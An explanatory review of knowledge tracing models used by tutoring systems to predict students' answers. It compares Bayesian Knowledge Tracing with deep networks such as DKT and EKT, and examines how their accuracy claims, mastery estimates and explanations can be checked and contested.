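# How deep learning predictions of student performance are explained, checked and held to account

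## How models predict student performance and why their predictions are hard to explain

Knowledge tracing uses the sequence of a student's past answers to estimate what the student knows and predict their next answers. Many intelligent tutoring systems, which set and mark exercises and choose what comes next, depend on it. Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced the idea in the 1990s with a statistical model that needs four numbers per skill. Since 2015, researchers have published hundreds of versions built on neural networks, which can have hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, none with an assigned meaning.

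Schools act on these predictions. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of course notes on the older model, lists two main uses: deciding when a student has mastered a skill and can move on, and telling teachers which skills a student still lacks. A wrong estimate can keep a student practising a skill she has already mastered or move her on before she is ready.

The model works from the system's log, which records the exercise at each step, its concept (the skill or topic someone has tagged it with) and whether the answer was right. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2015), by Piech, Bassen and colleagues, includes one such history from a student working through eighth-grade mathematics on the website Khan Academy. She answers two square-root exercises correctly, then misses one on finding where a line crosses the x-axis. She then does 47 more exercises on x-intercepts, y-intercepts and graphing. After every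 answer, the model estimates the probability that she would get each type of exercise right if it came next. Piech and colleagues interpret the resulting curves as showing that she seems to master both kinds of intercept and then has trouble transferring that knowledge to graphing linear equations.

The log records only students' answers, so any claim about their mastery is an inference. In *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) object to work that treats the task as pure prediction. They argue that the real target is the student's state of knowledge, and that predicting answers is only the most popular way to check estimates of it. Because nobody can observe a state of knowledge directly, researchers train and rank their models on how well they predict the next answer. A model may predict answers well and still give a poor account of what the student knows.

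### Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

Corbett and Anderson's model, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), runs separately for each concept. It allows a student only two states, having learned the concept or not, and keeps a running probability that the student is in the first. That probability is the mastery estimate. Developers fit four parameters to the records of earlier students:

- the prior, the chance that a student has already learned the concept before the first exercise;
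- the learning rate, the chance that a student who has not learned it does so while working an exercise;
- the guess rate, the chance of a right answer without having learned it;
- the slip rate, the chance of a wrong answer despite having learned it.

In the classic version students never forget. Write m for the current mastery estimate, g for guess, s for slip and t for the learning rate. An answer first changes m by Bayes' rule, which weighs how likely that answer would be in each of the two states:

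after a right answer: m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g]

after a wrong answer: ms / [ms + (1 − m)(1 − g)]

The model then accounts for the chance t that the student learned something from the exercise itself, so m becomes m + (1 − m)t. The predicted chance of a right answer next time is m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g.

A model might start with a 0.40 probability that a student has learned a concept, a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. If the student's first answer is right, there are two possible explanations: the student had learned the concept and did not slip, with probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, or had not learned it and guessed correctly, with probability 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The estimated probability of mastery therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The learning step adds 0.25 × 0.15, bringing it to 0.79. The predicted chance of a right answer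 on the next exercise is then 0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.20, or 0.75.

| History so far | Mastery after Bayes' rule | Mastery after the learning step | Predicted chance of a right answer next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers yet | – | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Right | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Right, right | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Wrong | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In the second row, 0.79 is the probability that the student has learned the concept, while 0.75 is the probability that she will answer one future question correctly, which also depends on slips and lucky guesses. With these parameters, the second probability always stays between 0.20 and 0.90, whatever the student knows. Tutors commonly set the mastery threshold, the cutoff at which a student may stop practising, at 95%, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021). Two right answers in a row raise this student's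 mastery estimate just above that threshold. A system that applied the same cutoff to the predicted chance of a right answer would never let her stop practising.

A teacher can redo all of this with a calculator, and the parameters also have a meaning outside the model. A fitted guess rate of 0.6 on questions with free-text answers would suggest a problem with the exercises or the data. *KT Learning Lab 1* recommends looking for skills with very high guess or slip rates as candidates for redesign.

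Readable parameters can still be wrong. If guess and slip add up to more than 1, a right answer lowers the estimate of mastery and a wrong answer raises it. With a guess rate of 0.6 and a slip rate of 0.5, for example, a right answer lowers mastery from 0.40 to 0.36. Developers therefore constrain the values; Corbett and Anderson originally kept guess below 0.3 and slip below 0.1. *A Systematic Review of Deep Knowledge Tracing (2015-2025)* (2025) notes a subtler weakness, that different combinations of the four parameters can yield identical predictions. The answers alone then cannot show whether a class guesses a lot or knew the material beforehand, even though each combination is easy to interpret.

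### Deep Knowledge Tracing

Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT), by Piech and colleagues, replaces the named parameters and the separate model for each concept with one recurrent neural network. This kind of network processes a sequence step by step and passes a set of numbers from each step to the next.

Each answer enters as a list of zeros with a single one in it. The Khan Academy data have 69 exercise types, so a list that covers every combination needs 138 places, one for "type 1, right", one for "type 1, wrong" and so on. (For data with very many exercises, Piech and colleagues swap this list for a shorter random code.) The network multiplies the list by one table of weights, multiplies the numbers left over from the previous step by another, adds the results and squeezes each sum into the range from −1 to 1. What comes out is the hidden state: 200 numbers, in the original experiments, that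 summarise the student's history up to that point. A third table of weights converts the hidden state into a probability for every exercise type. In symbols:

h_t = tanh(W_hx x_t + W_hh h_(t−1) + b_h)

y_t = σ(W_yh h_t + b_y)

Here x_t is the encoded answer, h_t is the hidden state, and y_t is the list of predictions. Each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main results come from a more complex variant, the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, whose units keep their values until a learned gate clears them.

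Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. At each step, only the prediction for the exercise the student met next counts towards the score. The other predictions get no direct correction at that step, but a tutor that assesses all the concepts at once needs them. In *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that DKT was accurate on recorded answers but often inconsistent about concepts in live use, and they suspect that the training objective is the cause.

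*How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) reports that for 50 skills, BKT has 200 parameters, while DKT with 200 LSTM units has roughly 250,000. The extra flexibility lets DKT use information that BKT ignores. BKT discards the order in which a student moves between topics and cannot carry evidence from one topic to another, while DKT processes the whole sequence. Students who do well on early topics tend to do well on later ones (Khajah and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.39 in one data set), and DKT can learn this pattern without having it built in.

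In deep knowledge tracing (DKT), no weight or entry of the hidden state stands for guessing, slipping or knowing how to find an intercept. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) argues that this lack of meaningful parameters makes it hard to understand how the model reaches a prediction or what errors it is prone to. DKT also doesn't estimate mastery of a skill. Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019), in *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, point out that it only predicts success on each actual problem, so they had to average its predictions over a skill's items to get a mastery estimate. Nor does DKT guarantee that a right answer raises estimated mastery, as Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) does when its guess and slip rates are sensible. The 2025 review cites work by Yeung and Yeung in which predictions of mastery sometimes fell after correct answers.

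Piech and colleagues described their model as allowing "straightforward interpretation". To support this, they gave the trained network a correct answer on exercise i, recorded the probability it then predicted for a correct answer on exercise j, and divided that by the sum of the probabilities for j after a correct answer on each exercise in turn. A high ratio suggests that success on i goes with success on j, and they report that the resulting map recovered which exercises are prerequisites for which. The map is useful for designing a curriculum, but it doesn't explain why the model made the prediction it did about graphing for the student in their own example after she had given fifty answers.

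### How much accuracy the network added

If networks predicted far better than readable models, a school might accept that the networks' predictions are hard to explain. The first results suggested that they did. Piech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random correct answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with an AUC of 0.86 orders 86% of such pairs correctly.

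On a public data set from ASSISTments, an online tutor for school mathematics, DKT had an AUC of 0.86. BKT scored 0.67 in the same study, and its best result in the literature was 0.69. The much-quoted gain of 25% is DKT's improvement over that 0.69. On the Khan Academy data, DKT scored 0.85 and BKT scored 0.68. A baseline that used no information about the individual student, only how often students in general get each exercise right, scored 0.62 on the ASSISTments data and 0.63 on the Khan Academy data.

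Within months, two groups had accounted for most of DKT's gain over BKT. Khajah and colleagues reran plain BKT on the ASSISTments data and got 0.73. They suspect that Piech and colleagues had scored BKT by averaging over skills, which lowers the result, but scored DKT by pooling all answers. This difference would account for 31.6% of the reported gap. When Khajah and colleagues extended BKT to allow for forgetting, as others had proposed years before, it reached 0.83, which closed another 50.6% of the gap.

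In *Back to the basics*, Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016) found that about a quarter of the rows in the ASSISTments data were duplicates. When an exercise has two concept tags, the file lists the same answer on two consecutive rows, so a model that processes all concepts together has already received the answer when it predicts the second row. Wilson and colleagues could reproduce the 0.86 reported for DKT only with the duplicates left in. Without them, DKT was matched or beaten by models from item response theory, which assigns each student an ability and each question a difficulty. The results were the same on two other data sets, though DKT had to use coarser exercise labels there because the finer ones required too much computation.

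Khajah and colleagues took DKT's score of 0.86 from the original paper, so the duplicates may also explain some of the remaining 0.03 gap in their ASSISTments comparison. Their results are cleaner on two data sets where they ran DKT themselves. The fully extended BKT scored 0.75 against DKT's 0.76 on a college engineering course, and 0.85 against 0.84 on Spanish exercises.

Networks have improved since then, but it is less clear by how much. Gervet, Koedinger and colleagues (2020), in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, started from these contradictory results. In their comparison, networks did better than other models on large data sets and worse on small ones, according to *KT Learning Lab 4*, the companion notes on deep models. Most papers, according to the same notes, report large improvements which "mostly or entirely dissipate in the next paper". One cause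 is that researchers poorly separate training and test students. Another is that they tune their own model and leave rival models on old settings.

*Knowledge Tracing Models in Educational Data Mining* (Das Adhikary, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, March 2026) tested nine models on two sets of school mathematics data. The best accuracy (the share of answers predicted correctly) was 0.70 on ASSISTments and 0.77 on Finnish assessments, and logistic regression was highly competitive. In the copy of the ASSISTments data that Wilson and colleagues cleaned, students answered 64.5% of questions correctly, so predicting a correct answer every time would give an accuracy of about 0.65. Because the test gave each model 120 seconds of training on a laptop-class processor and deliberately left out the largest networks, it is weak evidence about how accurate large models can be, though it is good evidence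 that simple models remain worth trying.

*A Systematic Review of Knowledge Tracing and Large Language Models in Education* (Cho, AlMamlook and Gharaibeh, 2024) concludes that no current model excels at both accuracy and interpretability. Khajah and colleagues would have disputed that models had to trade much of one for the other, at least on the data of 2016. The 2025 review of 84 studies describes real-world adoption of deep models as limited, and *KT Learning Lab 1* still describes BKT as the most widely used algorithm at scale.

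The same review found AUC in 90.5% of its studies, but AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, not on whether the probabilities are accurate. If every probability a model gives were halved, its AUC would stay the same, but every student would appear to be struggling. A model is well calibrated if events it predicts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. If a well-calibrated tutor gives thirty pupils a 70% chance of answering tomorrow's first fractions question correctly, about twenty-one of them should do so. Any rule that compares a probability with a fixed cutoff relies on calibration. Das Adhikary and colleagues also report log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer after a prediction of 99% adds about five times as much to the loss as one after a prediction of 60%.

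### Terms for judging an explanation

Describing explanations requires different terms from accuracy and calibration, which describe predictions, and researchers have not used those terms consistently. The 2025 review distinguishes interpretability, which comes from a model's design, from explainability, which is added afterwards, but notes that many studies use the words interchangeably. *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* (Bai et al., 2024) makes much the same distinction between "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" methods. The table gives each term one meaning, using the example of a student learning about straight lines.

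| Term | Meaning | In a classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable by design | The model's own parameters or structure serve as the explanation | A teacher works through the BKT formulas and sees why one wrong answer took a student from 0.40 to 0.22. |
| Post-hoc explanation | A separate procedure computes the explanation after training | A tool removes the student's past answers one at a time, reruns the network and lists the answers that moved the prediction most. |
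| Global explanation | An account of what the model relies on across all students | The mathematics department learns that predictions for graphing depend mostly on earlier answers about slopes. |
| Local explanation | An account of one prediction for one student | A student learns that two missed slope exercises pulled her own prediction for graphing down to 35%. |
| Faithfulness | How well the explanation reflects what the model actually used | Her dashboard cites the two slope exercises, and the prediction does rise when someone deletes them from the record. |
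| Plausibility | How convincing the explanation is to a person, faithful or not | Her teacher accepts "weak on slopes" because it fits what he has seen, although the network relied on her error rate in all topics. |
| Stability | Whether the same explanation returns when the data split, random seed or method setting changes | The vendor retrains the network from a new random start, and the dashboard still cites the slope exercises. |
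| Validity | Whether a mastery estimate agrees with outside evidence of what the student knows | Students with an estimate of 0.95 on slopes go on to solve slope problems in a written test. |

*KT Learning Lab 4* describes work by Ding and Larson indicating that much of what DKT learns is how good a student is overall. An explanation based on particular concepts could therefore convince a teacher, and even fit the student, but still misdescribe how the model made its prediction.

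The 2025 review uses the term "sequential stability" in a different sense, to mean how consistent the estimates for a student are from one answer to the next. Only 3.6% of its studies measured this. Only 11.9% used any technique to make predictions understandable to educators, so most published models have no explanation to test.

### What accountability asks of an explanation

Suppose the system keeps the student on slopes while her classmates go on to graphing. To contest that, she or her parents would need to know which answers counted against her and whether the record of them is right. If a younger brother did Tuesday's exercises on her account, she could use a list of the answers that mattered to show which weren't hers, but she couldn't do that with a bare "35%". Her teacher, who has seen her work on paper, needs to notice when the estimate contradicts it, before the system wastes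 three weeks of her time. The school has to be able to show an outsider afterwards what grounds it had for relying on the system. This is also a legal matter under the EU's AI Act, which treats education as a high-risk area for AI.

Two separate questions run through all three cases. Does the explanation match the model? And does the model match the student?

A BKT explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself, but the model's conclusion can still be wrong. The student in the worked example passes the 95% threshold after two right answers. If she copied both from a neighbour, the calculation is correct but the conclusion is false. With DKT, the explanation may also be unfaithful. A post-hoc tool might correctly report that the network marked her down for mistakes in unrelated topics, which would give her good grounds for complaint. Or it might name two slope exercises that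 made no difference to the prediction, and she would base her appeal on them.

An auditor can check an explanation against the model by changing the model's inputs and watching how its predictions change, which requires access to the model. Checking whether the model is right about the student requires evidence from outside the log, such as a written test. *KT Learning Lab 4* notes that most large data sets contain no such evidence.

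## Estimating mastery of each concept from a neural network

Deep Knowledge Tracing has one hidden state for the whole student and no separate mastery estimate for a concept such as functions. Other networks keep a separate vector for each concept and convert it into a mastery estimate between 0 and 1. This estimate looks like the one from Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), but it isn't calculated from guess or slip rates.

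### A memory slot for each concept

*Dynamic Key-Value Memory Networks for Knowledge Tracing* (2016), by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, introduced DKVMN, a network with two tables. The key table describes the concepts and stays fixed once training ends. The value table holds a vector for each concept and changes after every answer. When a student reaches an exercise, the network compares it with each key to give each concept a weight, then bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the student's values. After the answer, it erases part of each value and adds new information in proportion to the same weights, so a concept with a weight of zero would keep its old value.

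The developer chooses only the number of concepts, and the network learns which exercises belong to each one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated students who answered 50 exercises drawn from five concepts. With five concept slots, the network sorted every exercise correctly, and each exercise had one weight near 1 and four near 0. With 50 slots, assigning each exercise to the slot with the largest weight no longer recovered the five groups exactly, though clustering the exercises by all their weights still did. The real data from ASSISTments had no known concept groups to check the results against. The network put its 110 exercise types into ten groups, and some of the groups look sensible. For example, one contained ordering fractions, ordering integers and ordering decimals.

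In *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, Ding and Larson found a less clear pattern in EdNet, a data set with millions of answers. They compared a question type that carried tag 77 with one that carried tags 77 and 179. They expected the slots that changed for the first type to be among those that changed for the second, but this didn't happen at any memory size they tried. This counts less against the network than it might seem to, because they had turned each combination of tags into a new skill with its own number, so nothing in the input showed that the two types shared a tag. Still, the slots a network learns don't come with names that a teacher would recognise.

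### How EKT predicts an answer

Exercise-aware Knowledge Tracing (*EKT*; Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reuses the memory and adds the text of the exercises and a list of concepts drawn up by experts. The text helps because exercises with the same tag can be very different. One exercise in the paper asks for the range of a quadratic function on an interval, and another asks for the y-intercept of a graph. Both are tagged "Function", so a model that uses only tags treats them as the same exercise.

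EKT first turns an exercise's text into numbers. Formulas become strings of tokens, so a square root becomes a root sign followed by the symbols under it. Each word or token has a vector of 50 numbers, which Liu and colleagues trained beforehand on 1.8 million exercises. An LSTM processes the text in both directions, and the network keeps the largest value of each of its 200 outputs across the text. Those 200 numbers are the exercise encoding, x. EKT records each answer as a list of 400 numbers, with x in the first half if the answer was right or the second half if it was wrong, and zeros in the other half.

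Next comes the question of how much the exercise bears on each concept. The exercise's concept tag has a learned vector v, and each memory slot i has a learned vector M_i. The network takes their inner product, which means that it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

β_i = exp(v · M_i) / Σ_j exp(v · M_j)

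With two slots and inner products of 2.0 and 0.6, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20. Liu and colleagues call β_i the impact weight. They considered simply giving the tagged concept a weight of 1 and all others 0, but they wanted practice on one concept to affect the student's standing on related ones.

Each slot has its own state H_i, a vector of 100 numbers. After an answer, EKT multiplies the encoded answer by the concept's weight β_i and passes the result, together with the old state, through an LSTM. In DKVMN a near-zero weight leaves the state almost unchanged, but in EKT the state can still change because the LSTM's gates also act on what it already holds. The estimated mastery of probability can therefore drift a little while the student practises only functions.

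To predict the next answer, EKT adds up the states using the new exercise's weights, puts the exercise encoding next to the sum, and passes both through two output layers:

s = Σ_i β_i H_i

prediction = σ(W_4 · ReLU(W_3 [s, x] + b_3) + b_4)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A variant of EKT also draws on the student's states at similar past exercises.

Suppose there are only two concepts, "Function" and "Inequality", and each state is one number instead of 100. The student's states are 0.6 for Function and −0.4 for Inequality, and the next exercise has weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The output layers then receive 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.40, along with the encoding of the exercise.

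### From a state to a mastery estimate

So far EKT has produced only a prediction. To get a mastery estimate for Function, Liu and colleagues reuse the trained output layers with a different input, a recipe they adapted from DKVMN. They set the weight of Function to 1 and all other weights to 0, so the layers receive 0.6 instead of 0.40. They also replace the exercise encoding with zeros, because they want to know about the concept and not about any particular exercise:

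mastery_i = σ(W_4 · ReLU(W_3 [H_i, 0] + b_3) + b_4)

The procedure needs no retraining and works for every concept after every answer, but the meaning of the number it produces is unclear. The output layers were trained to give the probability of a right answer to an exercise. Here they give that probability for an exercise whose encoding is all zeros, and no student ever answered such an exercise. The training objective, like DKT's, penalises wrong predictions of recorded answers and has no term that ties the readout to mastery or to anything else.

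Suppose the output in the toy case is σ(2s + x), where x is now a single number that is higher for easier exercises. For an exercise with x = 1, the prediction is σ(0.8 + 1), or 0.86. The mastery estimate for Function is σ(1.2 + 0), or 0.77. A second network adds 1 to every exercise's encoding and subtracts 1 again in the output layer. It makes the same prediction for every student on every exercise, so no accuracy test could tell the two networks apart, but its mastery estimate for Function is σ(1.2 − 1), or 0.55, instead of 0.77.

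This effect is more limited in the real EKT, because its text encoder keeps every number between −1 and 1. But its training doesn't fix where zero lies among the exercises either. Zero may well lie to one side of them, because the encoder takes the largest of about 27 values for each number, and the largest will tend to be positive.

Comparisons between estimates are more reliable than their absolute levels. In both toy networks, a student with a higher Function state gets a higher estimate, and a rise in the estimate means that the state rose. EKT's extra ReLU layer removes even this guarantee, though it may often hold in practice. A mastery threshold, however, depends on the level. If a school lets students move on at 0.95, whether a student passes may depend on an arbitrary feature of how the network encodes exercises. With BKT, the threshold at least applies to a quantity that the model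 defines.

Another problem is knowing which state belongs to which concept. EKT has 37 slots because its data have 37 concepts, but its formulas don't assign any slot to a particular concept, such as Function. Swapping two slots, together with their memory vectors and LSTM weights, would not change any prediction. A slot could also represent two related concepts. Liu and colleagues suggest inferring a state's concept from how the state changes. If a slot's mastery estimate rises and falls with the student's results on Function exercises, one can regard it as the Function state.

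That is a reasonable way to label a slot, but once someone has picked the slot because it follows the Function answers, the fact that it follows them can't also count as evidence for the estimate. It would be better to first pick the slot with the largest impact weight for the Function tag, and then check whether it follows the answers.

### What the EKT experiments covered

Liu and colleagues used mathematics records from Zhixue, an online learning system for high school students in China. After filtering, they had 5.6 million answers by 84,909 students to 15,045 exercises covering 37 top-level concepts. They trained on the first 60% to 90% of each student's answers and tested on the rest, repeating every run five times.

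EKT predicted better than all the baselines, which included BKT, DKT and DKVMN. It also beat another model from the same paper that encodes the text in the same way but keeps one state for the whole student. The paper gives these results in charts, without a table of values. EKT's advantage over the single-state model could come from the concept tags, which only EKT receives, rather than from keeping separate states.

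They also tested the models on students who were absent from the training data. With none of a student's answers as input, EKT had an AUC of about 0.72. All new students start from the same state, so the model could only have been ranking exercises, using their text and tags. Predictions improved as answers came in, but a good part of the model's accuracy comes from differences between exercises. The mastery readout leaves out this information by design, so a high AUC for EKT's predictions gives only limited support to its mastery estimates.

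The evidence for those estimates is a chart of one student's progress through 30 exercises on the six concepts she practised most. She answers every exercise on sets correctly, and her estimate for "Set" rises. A teacher could see at a glance that her final estimates are high for sets and inequalities, middling for solid geometry, sequences and probability, and low for functions.

At the third exercise, though, she answers a Function question correctly and her Function estimate goes slightly down. Liu and colleagues point this out and explain that the model may not track a student perfectly from only a few answers, but should do better as the record grows. This is plausible, but with almost 85,000 students they could have counted how often estimates moved the wrong way after three, thirty and a hundred answers. Qi Liu, Zhenya Huang and Enhong Chen worked on both EKT and the later survey by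 Liu and colleagues, which links students' acceptance of a model's conclusions to how interpretable and reasonable its estimates of their knowledge are. One chart is little evidence for judging whether EKT's estimates have those qualities.

Zhang and colleagues had done much the same for DKVMN, charting one student's mastery of five concepts over 50 exercises. They also had simulated data, in which every virtual student has a known ability on each concept, so they could have compared the network's mastery estimates with the true values. They checked the network's grouping of exercises against the simulation's known grouping, but did not check its mastery estimates this way.

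### Estimates that move the wrong way

Such a count exists for DKT, though not for EKT. In *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, Yeung and Yeung (2018) describe two problems they noticed while trying to replicate the original DKT results. Sometimes the prediction for a skill fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one. Predictions for skills the student wasn't practising also swung up and down from one step to the next, as if she kept learning and forgetting them.

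They trace the first problem to the training objective, which scores only the prediction for the next exercise. In the ASSISTments data, "Ordering Positive Decimals" often comes right before "Ordering Fractions". A student who misses the decimals exercise will probably miss the fractions exercise too, so the network learns to lower its prediction for fractions. The objective doesn't require it to lower its prediction for decimals, because the next exercise is on fractions.

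Yeung and Yeung checked whether decimals being a prerequisite for fractions could justify the network's odd movement. Of the students who missed a decimals exercise and were then given a fractions exercise, 82% missed that as well. In the opposite order, the figure was 80%. A prerequisite should produce a clear difference between the two orders. Because the figures are almost equal, they conclude that students probably acquire the two skills together.

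Their remedy adds three terms to the loss:

new loss = old loss + λ_r r + λ_1 w_1 + λ_2 w_2²

The term r is the prediction error on the exercise the student has just answered. Minimizing it raises that prediction after a right answer and lowers it after a wrong one. The term w_1 is the average size of the change in all predictions from one step to the next, and w_2² is the average squared change, so both penalize swings. The λs set the weight of each term.

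To measure the first problem, they scored each step +1 if the prediction for the exercise just answered moved in the right direction and −1 if it moved in the wrong direction. An average of 0.30 means that about 65% of the moves were right. The table converts all their scores this way. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary DKT first, then the figure for the version with the added terms.

| Data | Moves in the right direction | Average change per step (w_1) | AUC for the next answer |
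|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 65% → 72% | 0.083 → 0.023 | 0.821 → 0.823 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 81% → 91% | 0.028 → 0.012 | 0.737 → 0.737 |
| ASSISTments 2017 competition | 56% → 65% | 0.069 → 0.015 | 0.734 → 0.729 |
| College statics course | 37% → 74% | 0.136 → 0.007 | 0.816 → 0.835 |
| Simulated students | 42% → 95% | 0.043 → 0.020 | 0.826 → 0.826 |

On two of the five data sets, ordinary DKT's estimates moved in the wrong direction in more than half of all steps. Its AUC was above 0.81 on both, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

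Longer records may not solve the problem either. Students in the 2017 competition data averaged about 1,370 answers each, yet only 56% of DKT's moves were right. In the statics course, students averaged about 570 answers and 37% of the moves were right, though the model there tracked single exercises rather than concepts. EKT is a different network and might do better, but its loss also scores only the next answer, so it has no more protection against wrong moves than DKT had.

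The remedy removes many of the strange movements with almost no loss of accuracy, which is useful to anyone who has to show these curves to a student. But Yeung and Yeung trained the network to reproduce the last answer and keep its predictions steady, and then measured whether it did so. The improvement is therefore evidence that the penalties work, but not that the new estimates are closer to what students know.

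A model's estimates can also match the last answer too closely. On the simulated data, the corrected model's estimates after each answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.999, even though the simulation includes a 25% chance of guessing correctly. So when a weak student guesses right and a strong student makes a mistake, the model almost always gives the weak student the higher estimate for the exercise just answered. BKT's guess and slip rates are meant to prevent a single answer from having this much influence.

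The smoothing terms also have drawbacks. The formula in *Survey of Loss Augmented Knowledge Tracing* (2025) penalises every change in the estimated state by its size, although the survey describes the method as discouraging changes unless the student's answers give strong evidence for them. Under the formula, evidence changes the estimate only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty. The model may therefore be slow to register that a student has suddenly understood something after a good lesson. Yeung and Yeung say that they don't know how small the swings should be in a good model, and that their method does nothing for concepts the student hasn't practised yet, which a tutor needs to assess when it chooses new material.

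In the student record that Yeung and Yeung plotted, most of DKT's predictions rose or fell together, whatever the skill. Ding and Larson followed this up by giving the network an imaginary student's record of 100 correct answers in a row, all on one skill. They did this separately for three skills. The network's internal values ended up nearly the same for all three, and after 20 correct answers it predicted success on most other skills too. They take this as evidence that DKT mostly tracks overall ability.

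They then left the network's recurrent part at its random starting weights and trained only the output layer. On a cleaned version of the 2009 ASSISTments data, this gave an AUC of 0.79, against 0.82 with full training. If an untrained hidden state can support predictions almost as good, good predictions are weak evidence that a hidden state represents knowledge. EKT's separate states let the network store information specific to each concept, but its training objective doesn't require it to use them that way.

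### Distributions and levels of mastery

*KeenKT* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents a student's state at each step as a probability distribution, because a single number can hide why a student got a question wrong. For example, two students might miss the same division question, one because she doesn't understand division and the other because she was careless. The distribution has four parameters, which set its position, its width, how far it leans to one side and how heavy its tails are. The hope is that carelessness and ignorance will produce distributions with different shapes.

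The width also affects the prediction. KeenKT computes a confidence κ between 0 and 1, which falls as the distribution's variance grows, and pulls the prediction p towards 0.5 accordingly:

final prediction = κp + (1 − κ) × 0.5

With p = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, for example, the final prediction is 0.7. A teacher would need to see κ as well to tell whether the 0.7 comes from a moderate estimate with high confidence or a high estimate with low confidence.

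Li and colleagues compared KeenKT with ten other models on six data sets. It had the highest AUC on all six, by margins from 0.003 to 0.041, and the highest accuracy on four. Replacing the distributions with ordinary vectors lowered the AUC on the 2009 ASSISTments data from 0.861 to 0.843, so the distributions seem to help prediction. The evidence on whether they separate careless students from confused ones again comes from a single student, followed for 50 steps. The paper's measure of her mastery of each concept is the model's predicted result on questions about that concept.

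The student answers five questions on ordering fractions and decimals correctly, misses one, then gets two more right. Her estimate stays high throughout, which is desirable, but plain BKT would also keep it high. With the parameters of the earlier worked example, BKT estimates mastery at 0.998 after five right answers and one wrong one.

She misses five questions on evaluating expressions, gets one right and then misses five more. KeenKT's estimate hardly rises after the right answer, whereas BKT's, with the same parameters, would jump from 0.17 to 0.56. KeenKT's estimate looks more accurate, given the five misses that followed. But nobody recorded why she got that one question right, or why she missed the one on fractions. Testing the central claim would require data that identify which mistakes were careless.

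*MOSAIC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a single number for the student's mastery of each concept, another for each cluster of related concepts, and another for overall proficiency. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turns a description of each step into a vector. The description covers the question, the answer, behaviour such as the number of attempts, and any discussion with other students. A smaller network uses these vectors to track the student, and three output layers convert the network's state into the three kinds of estimate. An extra loss term penalises the squared differences between the concept and cluster estimates, and between the cluster and overall estimates.

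The tests cover only predictions of the next answer at the concept level. MOSAIC's AUC was 0.881 on ASSISTments, 0.886 on EdNet and 0.862 on a set of Chinese university online courses, compared with 0.847, 0.856 and 0.834 for the best rival. Its AUC on ASSISTments fell to 0.865 without the extra loss term and to 0.860 without the discussion text. The second drop is puzzling because Li and colleagues describe the ASSISTments data as answer logs with skill tags and mention no discussions in it.

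They did not test the cluster and overall estimates, and they discuss interpretability only in general terms, without a chart of even one student. The loss is a reason to be careful with those two estimates, because only the concept estimate is trained on students' answers. The other two are trained only to match neighbouring estimates, which they could do perfectly by copying the concept estimate. A student who is good at solving equations and poor at graphing them needs a cluster estimate that takes account of both, but the penalty is smallest when all three estimates are the same. If a dashboard showed her 0.8 for the concept, 0.8 for algebra and 0.8 overall, the scores would look like three separate pieces of evidence, even though the last two might be copies of the first.

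## Explaining a prediction by similar past exercises

A mastery estimate shows how well a student knows a concept, but not why a model expects her to solve a particular exercise. A teacher might explain that expectation by pointing to a similar exercise the student solved last month. Some networks seem to allow the same kind of explanation. They combine the steps of a student's history in a weighted sum, and researchers call the weight on each past step its attention weight. Developers then present the past exercise with the largest weight as the reason for the prediction. *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* classes such displays as explanations built into the model.

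### How EKT weights past exercises

EKT and its 2018 predecessor, the Exercise-Enhanced Recurrent Neural Network (EERNN), which keeps one state for the whole student, both have attention variants. The basic versions predict from the student's latest state, which may have lost information from early in a long record. The attention variants instead use the states after every past exercise.

The model compares the text encoding x of the new exercise with the encoding of each old one. It uses their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. That similarity is the attention weight α_j, and the model adds up the past states h_j accordingly:

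h_att = Σ_j α_j h_j, where α_j = cos(x_new, x_j)

EKT does this for each of its concept states, using the same weights for all of them. The prediction then uses the sum instead of the latest state.

Suppose a student has done three exercises, whose similarities to the new one are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose also that each state is a single number, and the three states are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying each state by its similarity and adding the results gives 0.72 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.67, mostly from the first exercise. The similarities serve as weights, but they add up to 1.5, so a weight of 0.9 doesn't mean that the first exercise accounts for 90% of the prediction.

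Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with one student's twentieth exercise. Both models predict that she will get it right, and both put a large weight on exercise 4, which she had answered correctly. The two exercises share the concept "Solid Geometry", and exercise 4 is much harder, so a teacher could readily accept this explanation. EKT puts more weight on exercise 4 than EERNN does, which they attribute to its use of concept tags. But the tags don't appear in the formula for the weights, so they can only have affected the weights indirectly, by changing what the text encoder learned during training.

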